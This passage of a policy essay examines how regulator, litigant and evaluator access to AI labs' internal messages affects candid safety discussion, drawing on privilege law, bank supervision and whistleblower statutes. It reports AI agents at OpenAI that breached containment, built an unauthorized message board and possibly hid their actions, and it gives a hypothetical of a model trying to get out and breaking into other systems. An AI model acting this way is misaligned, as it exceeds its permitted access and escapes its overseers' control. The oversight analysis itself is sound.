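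The three also urged the company to keep Altman's public promise, made on September 12, to give independent evaluators continuing access like an employee's. An evaluator who really had that access could read many everyday messages. The people who would be writing those messages evidently did not expect this to chill them, though METR can't sue anyone, and employees would be more comfortable with METR reading their messages than with a prosecutor doing so.

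### The warnings before the breach

The two OpenAI employees warned executives in writing about poor monitoring, months before the July breach. Other colleagues hesitated, for whatever reason, but these two were candid, and the failure came after executives received their warning.

According to Constantin, OpenAI said in late October that new monitors, run on a replay of the incident, had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This gives some support to the view that better monitoring was possible, though a replay is an easier test than live monitoring because the people who build the monitors know what went wrong. It is also unclear whether the two employees had asked for monitors like these. Still, 30 hours would have been long enough for someone to stop the agents.

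Outside access to OpenAI's internal messages could have prevented the breach only if an overseer had been reading them at the time, had noticed the warning among everything else staff wrote, and had the power to delay the tests. A subpoena would not have prevented it, because subpoenas usually arrive after the damage is done. A regulator would have had a better chance if the two employees could have forwarded their emails to it.

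The case for access after the breach is stronger, because OpenAI's voluntary answers omitted employees' warnings. Congressman Greg Casar first wrote to the company on August 10. In a follow-up letter, he noted that OpenAI had responded by pointing to published material, including a conference presentation, a blog post and the METR and Redwood inquiry. His office complained in a press release that the company was unwilling to provide what members of Congress had requested. The lawmakers, who learned of the warnings from The New York Times, wrote in October that OpenAI's August 31 reply had not mentioned them.

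### What the outside investigators could see

The inquiry that OpenAI pointed to was not in a position to find those emails, because its main sources did not include what OpenAI's staff had written about the AI agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and private reasoning, and from a message board that the agents had set up without permission, where roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

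| Question | Could the inquiry address it? |
|---|---|
| What the agents did, and why | Yes, for June 26 to July 13 |
| Whether the agents hid their actions | Yes, though AI tools did much of the reading |
| How the behavior arose in training | No, out of scope |
| Whether OpenAI's safeguards worked | No, out of scope |
| Whether OpenAI investigated the breach properly | No, out of scope |

The employees had warned about monitoring, which was outside the agreed scope because it is a safeguard. The investigators could not query the main model involved, and they had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the terms. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

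Within those limits, the staff seem to have been candid. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine researchers and described many of them as forthcoming. When the investigators reported gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more, so the number of transcripts grew from about 285 to about 1,300. This is decent evidence that a lab's researchers will talk frankly to outsiders when management approves. It is little help in predicting how they would talk to an agency that might fine the company, and the firing of METR's main technical contact five weeks after publication may have changed how they would talk to METR as well.

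In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that their investigation might lead developers not to invite outsiders after future incidents. They said this had influenced judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. Auditors who depend on future invitations have a reason to write guardedly, as do engineers who fear lawsuits.

Compulsory access would free the auditor from that worry but could make the staff more guarded, so neither kind of access is clearly better at getting at the truth. Lawmakers have mostly objected to the voluntary kind. Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator from Connecticut, told Altman he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted the independent auditing of its agents' failures. According to The Decoder, METR wants more access for a thorough investigation, including the ability to run the models, search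 the training data and interview staff. Interviews would be less useful if the people who knew most had become afraid to speak.

### Messages that surface in lawsuits

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he helped found, has revealed more about how AI's leaders discuss safety in private than any regulator has. Internal Tech Emails, the newsletter that published *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026), has released more than 65 documents from the case. In one, from January 2016, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind told Musk that openly releasing AI was "actually very dangerous" and could increase the risk to the world. In another email that day, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's leading scientist, wrote that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer, but that sharing everything was still useful for recruitment.

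Sutskever's remark embarrasses a company that had promised openness. Yet OpenAI published the email itself in 2024, because Musk's reply, "Yup," suggested that he agreed. The writer of a frank message can't know which side it will help ten years later. That uncertainty might make a careful person write less, but it also makes the expected harm smaller than a single damaging exhibit suggests.

Discovery in the case produced entries from the personal journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as well as company email. Writing a concern in a private notebook instead of the company's chat therefore offers less protection than people may assume.

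The lawsuit also revealed the clearest instance of someone at an AI lab changing how they communicated because of who might read it. In 2023 Sutskever wrote a long memo for OpenAI's independent directors about Altman's conduct. He testified in 2025 that he had sent it using a form of disappearing email because he feared it would leak. No other case provides sworn testimony about both the behavior and the motive. But he sent the memo before Musk sued, and the reader he most needed to avoid was Altman. The memo was also about a chief executive's honesty, so it does not show how researchers discuss a model's odd behavior. The directors still received his warning, and lawyers later questioned him about it despite his precaution.

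### The antitrust suit

A lawsuit filed in September 2026 directly threatens safety discussion, which most lawsuits threaten only incidentally. The plaintiffs allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a plaintiff who wins can collect three times the damage suffered. Good intentions are a poor defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. If someone messages a counterpart at a rival lab to propose that nobody train models whose reasoning people can't monitor, the message may be sensible safety work, but it may also give a plaintiff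 the evidence they need.

Balesni's work on commitments across companies required such messages. Any discussion of "pacing" might also require them. Pacing is Wang's term for controlling the speed of development, and it became popular through a petition that 394 OpenAI employees signed. The person who writes such a message has little to lose, since a suit of this kind seeks money from the companies. But the companies' lawyers would be very worried, and would ordinarily tell staff to stop discussing development speed with competitors or to do it only with a lawyer present.

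If that happened, researchers would lose touch with the few people outside their company who understand the problem as well as they do. Fear of customer lawsuits would be chilling discussion of a central safety topic. The suit is too recent to show whether this will happen. A government agency could reduce the risk by stating what kinds of safety cooperation it considers lawful, though it could not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

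### Leaks and public criticism

Internal chats from Anthropic leaked to The New York Times in June 2026. Leaks are hard to plan for because no judge limits what a reporter may see and nobody warns the writers. They also give managers a reason to restrict who can read a channel, as Meta did with its research after 2021. The leak alone doesn't show that Anthropic's staff wrote differently afterward. Establishing that would require comparing the same channels before and after June and examining any private ones that people opened in response.

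Some Google DeepMind staff in London object to a limit on their public speech, a non-disparagement agreement that forbids them to criticize the company. Many signed it as a condition of their job. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) retells The Washington Post's reporting from early November. One employee told the newspaper that even if the terms are unenforceable, their purpose is "to basically intimidate people."

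According to the same reporting, staff were quite candid with one another. Employees organized a discussion group about the agreement, dozens took part, and some openly compared the terms to George Orwell's *1984*, even though their employer could presumably find out. The staff who talked to the Post did so anonymously, so the agreement seems to have suppressed public criticism, but it doesn't seem to have suppressed internal argument, at least on this subject. Staff may not be as blunt about a particular model's dangers, because a manager may tolerate complaints about a contract more easily than a warning that could delay a release.

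### Which readers people fear

The cases differ in who was reading and in what the speaker could lose, and only a few include any observed change in behavior.

| Case | Actual or likely reader | What the speaker could lose | Did behavior change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dismissals | The employer | A job and a reputation | Probably, by the fired researchers' account |
| Warnings before the breach | Executives, then reporters | Standing with executives | No, the two employees wrote anyway |
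| Sutskever's memo | Colleagues, through a leak | His position at the company | Yes, he used disappearing email |
| Antitrust suit | Plaintiffs' lawyers | Little personally; the company could owe damages | Too early to tell |
| Anthropic leak | Reporters and the public | Privacy, and perhaps the employer's trust | Unknown |
| DeepMind's agreement | The employer, then the public | A legal dispute with Google | In public, probably; internally, not on this topic |

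Fear of the employer has the most evidence behind it. It appears in complaints from 2024 and 2026 and at two companies, and it is consistent with current OpenAI staff signing the 2024 letter anonymously. Much of this evidence comes from people in a dispute with their employer, so its consistency is weaker support than it seems. Sutskever's testimony provides one good example of fear of leaks. There is a clear motive to fear plaintiffs, but this fear has not been shown to affect safety discussion at an AI lab, although evidence from Google and Meta gives reason to expect that it would.

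None of the people in these cases said that they had held back because a regulator might read their messages. This is weak evidence against a large effect. Agencies only began demanding AI labs' safety records on this scale in the second half of 2026, so staff have had only months to react. People who speak to reporters about safety also tend to want more regulation, so they are unlikely to name regulators as the problem. Staff who do fear regulators can write less, and have no reason to say so. If a company's lawyers feared regulators and advised staff to write carefully, staff might describe this as pressure from the company.

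The effect of regulator access at OpenAI will be particularly hard to isolate, because California's attorney general sent the company an investigative subpoena in the same week that it fired the three researchers. The FTC's demand followed on October 14. If the safety team wrote less that month, either the dismissals or the investigations could explain it. Anthropic is a partial comparison, because the FTC sent it a demand on the same day. A drop in frank messages at OpenAI but not at Anthropic would suggest that the dismissals mattered more, while a similar drop at both would point to the regulators' demands.

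## Legal protection for safety discussion, and limits on what overseers read

The FTC's duty of confidentiality has such large exceptions that it gives lab staff little assurance about what will happen to their messages. Lawmakers have promised more to other industries. Anyone designing a similar promise for AI labs has to decide:

- whether it covers only opinions and analysis, or facts as well;
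- whether it works against the regulator, plaintiffs, the public or all three;
- which uses it forbids, since an overseer might be free to read a message but not to base a fine on it;
- what exceptions it has;
- whether the company must keep the records at all.

Hospitals got a legal privilege for their safety reports, while airline pilots got a limit on how theirs can be used. Rules on how long records must be kept are easy to forget, but protecting candid records does little for an overseer if the company may delete them after a day.

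| Model | What it covers | Who cannot get the material | Can the overseer punish the company over it? | Must the company keep records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank supervision | Whatever a bank gives its supervisor | Plaintiffs and the public, from the supervisor | Yes | Yes, in detail |
| Self-critical-analysis privilege | Opinions in a confidential internal review | Plaintiffs, in the few courts that accept it | Yes, since courts rarely apply it to agencies | No |
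| State environmental audit privilege | The report of a voluntary audit | Plaintiffs and officials in state cases | Usually not on the basis of the report | Only what environmental law already requires |
| EU AI Act | Whatever officials obtain | Rivals and the public | Yes | Yes, mainly technical documentation |

### What bank examiners may read

Examiners from the Federal Reserve and other US agencies can inspect nearly every record a bank has, even when they don't suspect wrongdoing. Some monitor the largest banks all year. According to JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It*, examiners can also interview a bank's lawyers in full and examine those lawyers' records. Privilege usually limits such interviews in SEC and Justice Department investigations.

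The law keeps most bank examination results private. Reports and ratings belong to the agency, and the bank may not publish them. An examiner who reveals borrowers' names or their collateral without permission faces a fine or up to a year in prison, according to PocketLaw's *Section 1906*. Banking agencies can share data with the FTC or the attorney general for merger reviews, but the recipient must give written notice before sending it to anyone else. Congressional committees keep their access, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 12, §1828b*.

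A company that shows a privileged document to an outsider ordinarily loses the privilege against everyone. Most courts reject selective waiver, which would let a company show a document to the government and still withhold it from plaintiffs. K&L Gates cites a 2012 appeals ruling that such disclosure waives the privilege "as to the world at large." The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) argued that it had given privileged papers to a defense audit agency involuntarily. Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators* quotes the court's answer that MIT had made its choice when it became a defense contractor. A lab that hires an auditor under the voluntary White House Accord would have an even weaker argument that its disclosure was involuntary.

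Congress exempted banks from this rule. Lathrop GPM's *Commercial Financial Services Brief* explains that a bank can give its supervisor a privileged document and keep the privilege against everyone else, so it can satisfy the examiner without weakening its position in court. But the exemption covers only the agencies listed in the statute, and Congress left the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau off the list when it created the bureau in 2010. Mondaq's *Dodd-Frank Update* describes the bureau's argument that the exemption covered it anyway. Congress added the bureau to the list in 2012. A new agency that supervised AI labs would also fall outside the exemption unless Congress added it.

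Lawyers still dispute whether bank examiners can require banks to hand over privileged documents. *Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* argues that they cannot. Banks probably hand over many of these documents anyway, because they will face the same examiners next year.

Bank supervision offers confidentiality but no use limit, since a supervisor can penalize a bank for what it reads. In the earlier sketch of a researcher's decision, which uses invented figures, the researcher stops writing once the chance that someone uses the message against them passes 0.04. Suppose lawsuits alone create a chance of 0.02. Regulator access adds 0.01 because plaintiffs may obtain the regulator's copy, and 0.025 because the regulator itself may act on the message. The total is 0.055, so the researcher doesn't write. Bank-style confidentiality removes only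 the 0.01, which leaves 0.045, still too high for the researcher to write. A use limit removes the 0.025, which leaves 0.03, and the researcher writes. With other figures confidentiality alone could be enough, so a good design depends on whether staff mainly fear the regulator or plaintiffs who might obtain its copy.

Secrecy also makes it harder to judge the supervisors. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Depositors could not see any of these findings. Examiners had found many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them in time.

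### Why courts resist a new privilege

American judges could protect safety discussion without Congress, and some once seemed ready to do so. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court in Washington refused to give a malpractice plaintiff the minutes of meetings where doctors had reviewed a patient's care. The judge reasoned that doctors would not criticize one another constructively if their remarks could turn up in a lawsuit. The next year a court in Georgia extended this protection to Lockheed's review of its own equal-employment record, but only to the review's opinions and evaluations. These were early cases of the self-critical-analysis privilege, which Comair later failed to win for its pilots' reports.

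Most later courts have narrowed or rejected it. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman wanted the minutes of a ship's safety committee. The appeals court said that a company claiming the privilege would have to prove at least four things:

- the document came from a critical review of its own conduct;
- the public has a strong interest in such information continuing to flow;
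- the flow would shrink if opponents could obtain it;
- the company wrote the document in confidence and kept it confidential.

The shipowner lost mainly on the third requirement. The judges thought companies had plenty of other reasons to review safety before an accident, above all the wish to avoid lawsuits. A court would probably rule the same way against a lab whose sales depend on reliable models. A post in a team's channel might also fail the first requirement, because it is a quick remark rather than a review.

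The Supreme Court most directly examined the claim that disclosure chills candor in a case about university tenure. In 1985 the University of Pennsylvania denied tenure to Rosalie Tung, an associate professor in its business school, who alleged discrimination based on race, sex and national origin. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) subpoenaed her tenure file and those of five men who had received better treatment. The university withheld the referees' letters, the department chairman's evaluation and the committees' deliberations. It argued that the agency should have to prove a specific need for these documents, beyond their relevance, because referees would otherwise become less candid.

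In *University of Pennsylvania v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC)* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously refused to recognize a privilege for a university's confidential peer review files. Congress had extended the discrimination law to universities and given the EEOC broad access without creating such a privilege. Instead, it had made it a crime for EEOC staff to publicize, before any court case began, what they had collected. The justices noted that the evidence of discrimination would often be in the files the university wanted to withhold. They added that if the university won, writers, publishers, musicians and lawyers could all make the same claim.

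The justices had three reasons to doubt the chill. Many peer-review systems were not confidential anyway. The university's proposed test would still have allowed some disclosure, so the lack of a privilege "at most only incrementally worsened" the chill, according to the ruling as quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Excerpts From the Court's Decision*. And while some referees might become less candid, others might support their judgments with specific examples to avoid accusations of bias.

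That last prediction is the discipline effect, which the studies of the Federal Reserve later found along with conformity. The justices cited no measurements, though, so the ruling is weaker evidence of how people behave than of what judges will accept. The university's referees also had to write something once they agreed to evaluate a colleague, while nobody requires a lab researcher to post about three odd runs. But the point about incremental harm applies well to labs. Employers, plaintiffs and leakers can already read the channel, so another reader adds little fear unless that reader can do something the others cannot.

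The Supreme Court sometimes accepts that disclosure chills speech. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), it protected what patients tell their psychotherapists, partly because patients would otherwise not say it. Courts lose little evidence to such a privilege, since the evidence would not have existed without it. This is the best argument for protecting candid safety messages, but it applies only to messages people would not have written otherwise. The two OpenAI employees wrote their warnings without any promise of confidentiality.

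### Environmental audits in the states

State legislatures gave more protection to companies that checked their own pollution. Oregon passed the first environmental audit privilege in 1993, and more than twenty states adopted a privilege, immunity from penalties, or both. Under a typical law, a factory that hires someone to look for violations can keep the audit report out of court. The privilege does not cover measurements that the law requires, and a company usually loses the privilege if it fails to fix a violation promptly or uses the audit to commit fraud.

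The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed these state privilege laws, which let a company keep its report secret. In 1995 it instead began rewarding disclosure, by reducing or waiving most penalties for companies that found a violation themselves, reported it promptly and corrected it.

In 1998 the National Conference of State Legislatures compared facilities in states with and without audit laws and found little sign that the laws affected how much companies audited. *Coerced Confessions* (2008), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, studied companies that reported violations to the EPA and found some evidence that state immunity laws increased self-reporting, but none that privilege laws did. Facilities were also more likely to report themselves after a recent inspection or enforcement action.

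More auditing may not reduce violations. Mary Evans, Lirong Liu and Sarah Stafford (2011) followed factories in Michigan, where state law offered both privilege and immunity, and found that audits did not significantly affect long-term compliance with hazardous-waste rules. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico (2004) found that the violations companies reported to the EPA tended to be less serious than those its inspectors discovered.

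None of these researchers measured whether auditors wrote more frankly, though encouraging frankness was one purpose of the privilege. Still, their studies come closest to comparing hiding records with limiting the punishment for what they contain, and the results favor limiting the punishment. The results also suggest that inspections and leniency can work together, because a company that doesn't expect to be penalized has little reason to respond to a promise of lower penalties.

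### Asking for less

Staff need less legal protection if overseers collect fewer of their messages. One option is to let a regulator request messages only after a defined incident, such as a model reaching an outside system without permission. Most conversations would then stay inside the company. By Prat's reasoning, staff should also conform less if their messages are read only after the outcome is known. But a lab could avoid requests by not calling something an incident, so the definition has to depend on what the model did rather than the company's opinion of it. Such requests also come too late to prevent the first accident.

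A regulator could instead require a short record of each important safety decision. Before releasing a model, the lab would have to write down the evidence it considered, the objections, who made the decision and why. Managers will word the record carefully, but a duty to record objections makes it harder to leave them out. If OpenAI had kept such a record, it would have had to include the two warnings about monitoring or falsify the record by omitting them. An overseer would still need a way to catch false records, such as reading a sample of the messages behind a few decisions each year.

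Interviews let a reviewer ask what the documents omit, but people can hold back in an interview too. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, examine reviews in which an outsider checks whether a lab follows its own published safety rules. They list employee self-censorship as a significant limitation, and trace it to several causes:

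- fear of retaliation by managers or colleagues, or doubt that speaking up will change anything;
- the wish to keep a high salary, or a shared interest in releasing the model;
- worry that the review will prove the company knew of a danger and did nothing, which could establish negligence;
- uncertainty about whether a confidentiality agreement allows them to talk.

Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews, protection from retaliation, and a clear statement of what employees may tell the reviewer. Such a statement would cost a lab almost nothing, and the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals centered on the lack of one. They also suggest bonuses for compliance and penalties for noncompliance, which seems riskier, because people who lose money when a reviewer finds a problem have a reason to hide it. The paper's evidence on self-censorship comes mostly from other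 industries, so it doesn't show how common the problem is at labs. The paper also cites research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and told reviewers about problems they had not shared with senior managers.

A lab could hire a law firm as the reviewer, so that attorney-client privilege might cover the interviews and findings. But the lab would risk losing that privilege if it showed the findings to a regulator, because no statute protects its privilege the way one protects banks'. The firm would probably need technical help to judge the evidence. This arrangement is better suited to a lab that wants to learn its weaknesses privately than to one that wants to prove its safety to others.

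Overseers can also use technical means to limit what each side sees. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini by AVERI, an AI auditing organization, in which Google never saw the questions and AVERI never saw the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. This works for testing a model, but to judge whether a message contains a serious warning, someone has to read it or trust software to do so.

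### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is an example of reviewers seeing more than the public but not everything. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes based their October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and its feedback did not change their conclusions.

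The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They learned this without reading staff chat, which is decent evidence that a reviewer can find something important in a frank internal report. But a reviewer who sees only the report can't tell what its writers left out.

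METR had also criticized an earlier report, drawing on redacted passages, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Reviews can therefore be unfavorable even when access is limited and the company has power over publication.

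Anthropic has since widened METR's access. Anthropic says it can't publish everything, because some information could help attackers or rivals, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff received access close to that of Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

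METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. But METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it did so in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This safeguard takes little effort and lets the public know how much it has to take on trust.

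The same engagement exposed a gap between Anthropic's public and private documents. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and added that a higher figure was plausible. The public sentence was consistent with that estimate but left out the uncertainty, much as a researcher writing guardedly leaves out alarm.

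Preparing machine records for an outside reader helped Anthropic find an incident it had missed, without anyone reading a colleague's messages. In August, staff were assembling transcripts for METR when they found a set that the company's earlier scan for unauthorized internet access had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts.

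Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. SE Gyges rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access and some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. But that lack of authority probably makes employees more willing to talk to METR.

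In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the OpenAI breach, objects to relying on private judgment at all, arguing that nobody can develop safety standards if the public has to trust opaque judgments about risk. Outside scientists cannot find mistakes in evidence they never see. This is a serious drawback of confidential access, though it applies more to test results than to staff's half-formed guesses, which would be a poor basis for a standard.

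METR's promises of confidentiality also have a legal limit. METR sorts what it learns into six levels of secrecy and refers to the most sensitive projects by codename, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). These measures reduce leaks, but a private policy cannot override a subpoena. METR is reportedly under FTC investigation, so an employee who speaks to it in confidence cannot be sure that its notes will stay with METR. Congress could fix this by protecting an evaluator's notes as it protects reports to a patient safety organization.

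### Europe's confidentiality duties and tiered disclosure

Article 78 of the EU AI Act already requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, request only the data they strictly need, keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. Officials can still exchange information and issue warnings, and criminal law can still require them to disclose what they hold. A separate law gives people a right to request EU documents, with exceptions for commercial interests, legal advice and investigations.

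These rules should reassure a company worried about its rivals more than an engineer worried about blame. The Commission can still use a message to fine the lab, and Article 78 doesn't stop an American plaintiff from demanding the lab's own copy. European legal privilege may also be narrower, since in competition investigations it covers advice from independent lawyers but not from a company's own legal staff, as the EU's highest court confirmed in 2010. Nobody has tested whether the AI Office will follow the same rule.

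*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers give different readers different levels of detail. It covers the models that labs use for their own research, engineering and safety work, often before any public release.

| Topic | What the public might get | What regulators or trusted reviewers might get |
|---|---|---|
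| Capabilities | A general summary, sometimes after a delay | The model's relation to other models, and how much computing it uses |
| Usage | The kinds of task it performs | Which training systems it can change, and how long it works without human direction |
| Safety measures | A general description | Details of the monitoring, and attempts to defeat it |
| Governance | Rules for staff and incident reporting | More sensitive details of how the rules work |

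The questions have fixed subjects, so a lab could answer most of them from policies, logs and test results without handing over staff messages. California already requires large developers to send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and it exempts those summaries from its public records law. Charnock and colleagues admit that tiers cannot remove the risk that a regulator will find a practice alarming. They think companies should accept this risk because learning of a problem early lets them fix it.

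A tiered system fails if the company alone decides what goes in the public tier. A reviewer who sees both versions should be able to say that the public summary is misleading, as METR could with Anthropic's report. The reviewer also needs a way to report this to a regulator if the company refuses to correct the summary.

### Protection as a hiding place

The strongest objection to all these protections is that the people with the most to hide would use them most. American tobacco companies had lawyers oversee research on smoking so that they could claim privilege over the results. In 1998 a Minnesota court applied the crime-fraud exception and ordered the companies to release about 39,000 documents they had withheld. Meta's dispute over research on teenagers raised the same suspicion. A new privilege for safety discussion would give a lab's lawyers another ground for withholding inconvenient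 documents.

Defenders reply that a rule with exceptions can protect candid discussion without protecting concealment. Such a rule can leave the underlying facts unprotected, withdraw protection from anyone planning or hiding a crime, and require disclosure when people are in imminent danger. NASA's aviation program already has similar exceptions.

The reply is only partly convincing, because someone has to know enough about a hidden document to invoke the exception. A judge can read disputed messages in private, but usually only after the other side has given a reason for suspicion. In the Meta case, the other side had a reason only because researchers had repeated their lawyers' advice.

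A use limit handles this problem better than a privilege, which keeps the overseer from looking. Under a use limit, the overseer can read everything and notice concealment, but can punish only some of what it reads. The drawback is that staff must trust a reader who has seen their worst guesses, and an agency that finds something outrageous will be under pressure to break its promise not to punish it. That promise would therefore have to be in a statute that courts enforce against the agency, with penalties for officials who ignore it.

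### An illustration with one message

Suppose a legislature adopted the following rule. It is an invented illustration, not an existing law or anyone's published proposal.

After a defined incident, the regulator may read the messages about it, including opinions. It may use opinions to find facts and order repairs, but not as evidence for a penalty. Plaintiffs cannot obtain opinions that were written in good faith to identify or reduce a danger. Test logs, dates, decisions and the fact that someone objected remain available to both the regulator and plaintiffs. The lab must keep all of these records, and it loses the protection if it destroys them, misleads the regulator or uses the discussion to further a crime. If people are in imminent danger, the regulator may disclose whatever is needed to warn them.

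The researcher with the odd test runs posts a slightly fuller message: "Three of 200 runs tried to reach an outside server. I think it's trying to get out. We shouldn't ship until someone understands this." A manager replies, "Ship it, and delete those logs before the audit." The lab releases the model, which later breaks into another company's systems.

| Part of the exchange | What the regulator may do | What a plaintiff may get |
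|---|---|---|
| "Three of 200 runs tried to reach an outside server" | Read it and use it for a penalty | The statement and the logs |
| "I think it's trying to get out" | Read it, and use it to decide what to investigate | Nothing, unless an exception applies |
| "We shouldn't ship" | Read it, and ask who answered the objection | The fact, date and recipients of the objection, but not its wording |
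| "Delete those logs before the audit" | Read it and use it for a penalty | The whole instruction |

If the lab followed the manager's instruction to delete the logs, it would also lose the protection for the rest of the thread, so colleagues would have reason to refuse and lawyers to intervene.

Fact and opinion would be hard to separate. The phrase "tried to reach" implies that the model acted on purpose, but a tool fault could have produced the same three log entries. A judge could treat the entries as fact and the explanation as opinion, but staff would not know in advance where every judge would draw the line. They might respond by putting their guesses and their data in separate messages, which would make the data easier to find.

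Under this rule, plaintiffs would lose valuable evidence. A message like "I think it's trying to get out" is vivid proof that an employee saw the danger, and a dated note that somebody objected would move a jury less. The hope is that, in return, more people will write such messages while a colleague can still act on them.

The message can also prove that its author objected, so the protection should belong partly to the author, who could then release the message in their own defense even if the company wanted it kept private.

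## Confidential reporting channels and protected disclosure for lab staff

A rule like that helps only researchers who are willing to post under their own names. Someone who is more worried about their manager than about a court needs another reporting channel, and the channel they choose determines who learns their name.

| Route | What protects the author | Who may still learn the name | Who can fix the problem |
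|---|---|---|---|
| Internal anonymous line | Nobody has the name | A manager who recognizes the details | The company, at once |
| Report to a regulator | Confidentiality, and usually a law against retaliation | The regulator, and the employer if the case goes to court | The regulator, if it has the power |
| Report to a neutral third party | The recipient removes the name | The recipient's staff, or a court that subpoenas their notes | Nobody directly, though the recipient can warn others |
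| Public disclosure | Very little in the United States | Everyone, unless a reporter keeps the source secret | Whoever responds to public pressure |

Pilots can report safety problems in confidence to NASA, a neutral third party, but lab staff have no equivalent with legal backing. The safest outsider for them to confide in is probably their own lawyer, because attorney-client privilege covers that conversation.

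A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger for which the law forbids retaliation. Unlike with an anonymous report, the employer may know who made it. The law helps only after the employer has retaliated, and retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Her colleagues can't tell which account is true, and some will assume that OpenAI retaliated.

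None of these routes hides a concern from overseers. A message to an internal reporting line is a company record, and a plaintiff can demand it like any other. Leaving the name off helps the employee who wrote it, but the company's lawyers have as much reason to worry as before.

### California's SB 53

California's law, in force since January 2026, protects a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), would cover the researcher with the odd test runs. It might not cover an engineer on the chat product who came across the same logs, and it leaves out contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility.

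Covered employees can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk." This is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
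- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

Three test runs that tried to reach an outside server would rarely give anyone reasonable cause to expect 50 deaths. Sayidali and colleagues criticize the threshold for this reason, but they overlook that the law also protects employees who report violations of the state's AI transparency act, which SB 53 created. That act requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If a lab promises in its framework to investigate unexplained network access before a release and doesn't, the researcher can report that without predicting a catastrophe. Staff at a company with a vaguer framework have less to report.

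An employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. An employee who alleges retaliation must show that the report contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway. A judge considering a temporary order against the company must also weigh the chilling effect on other employees.

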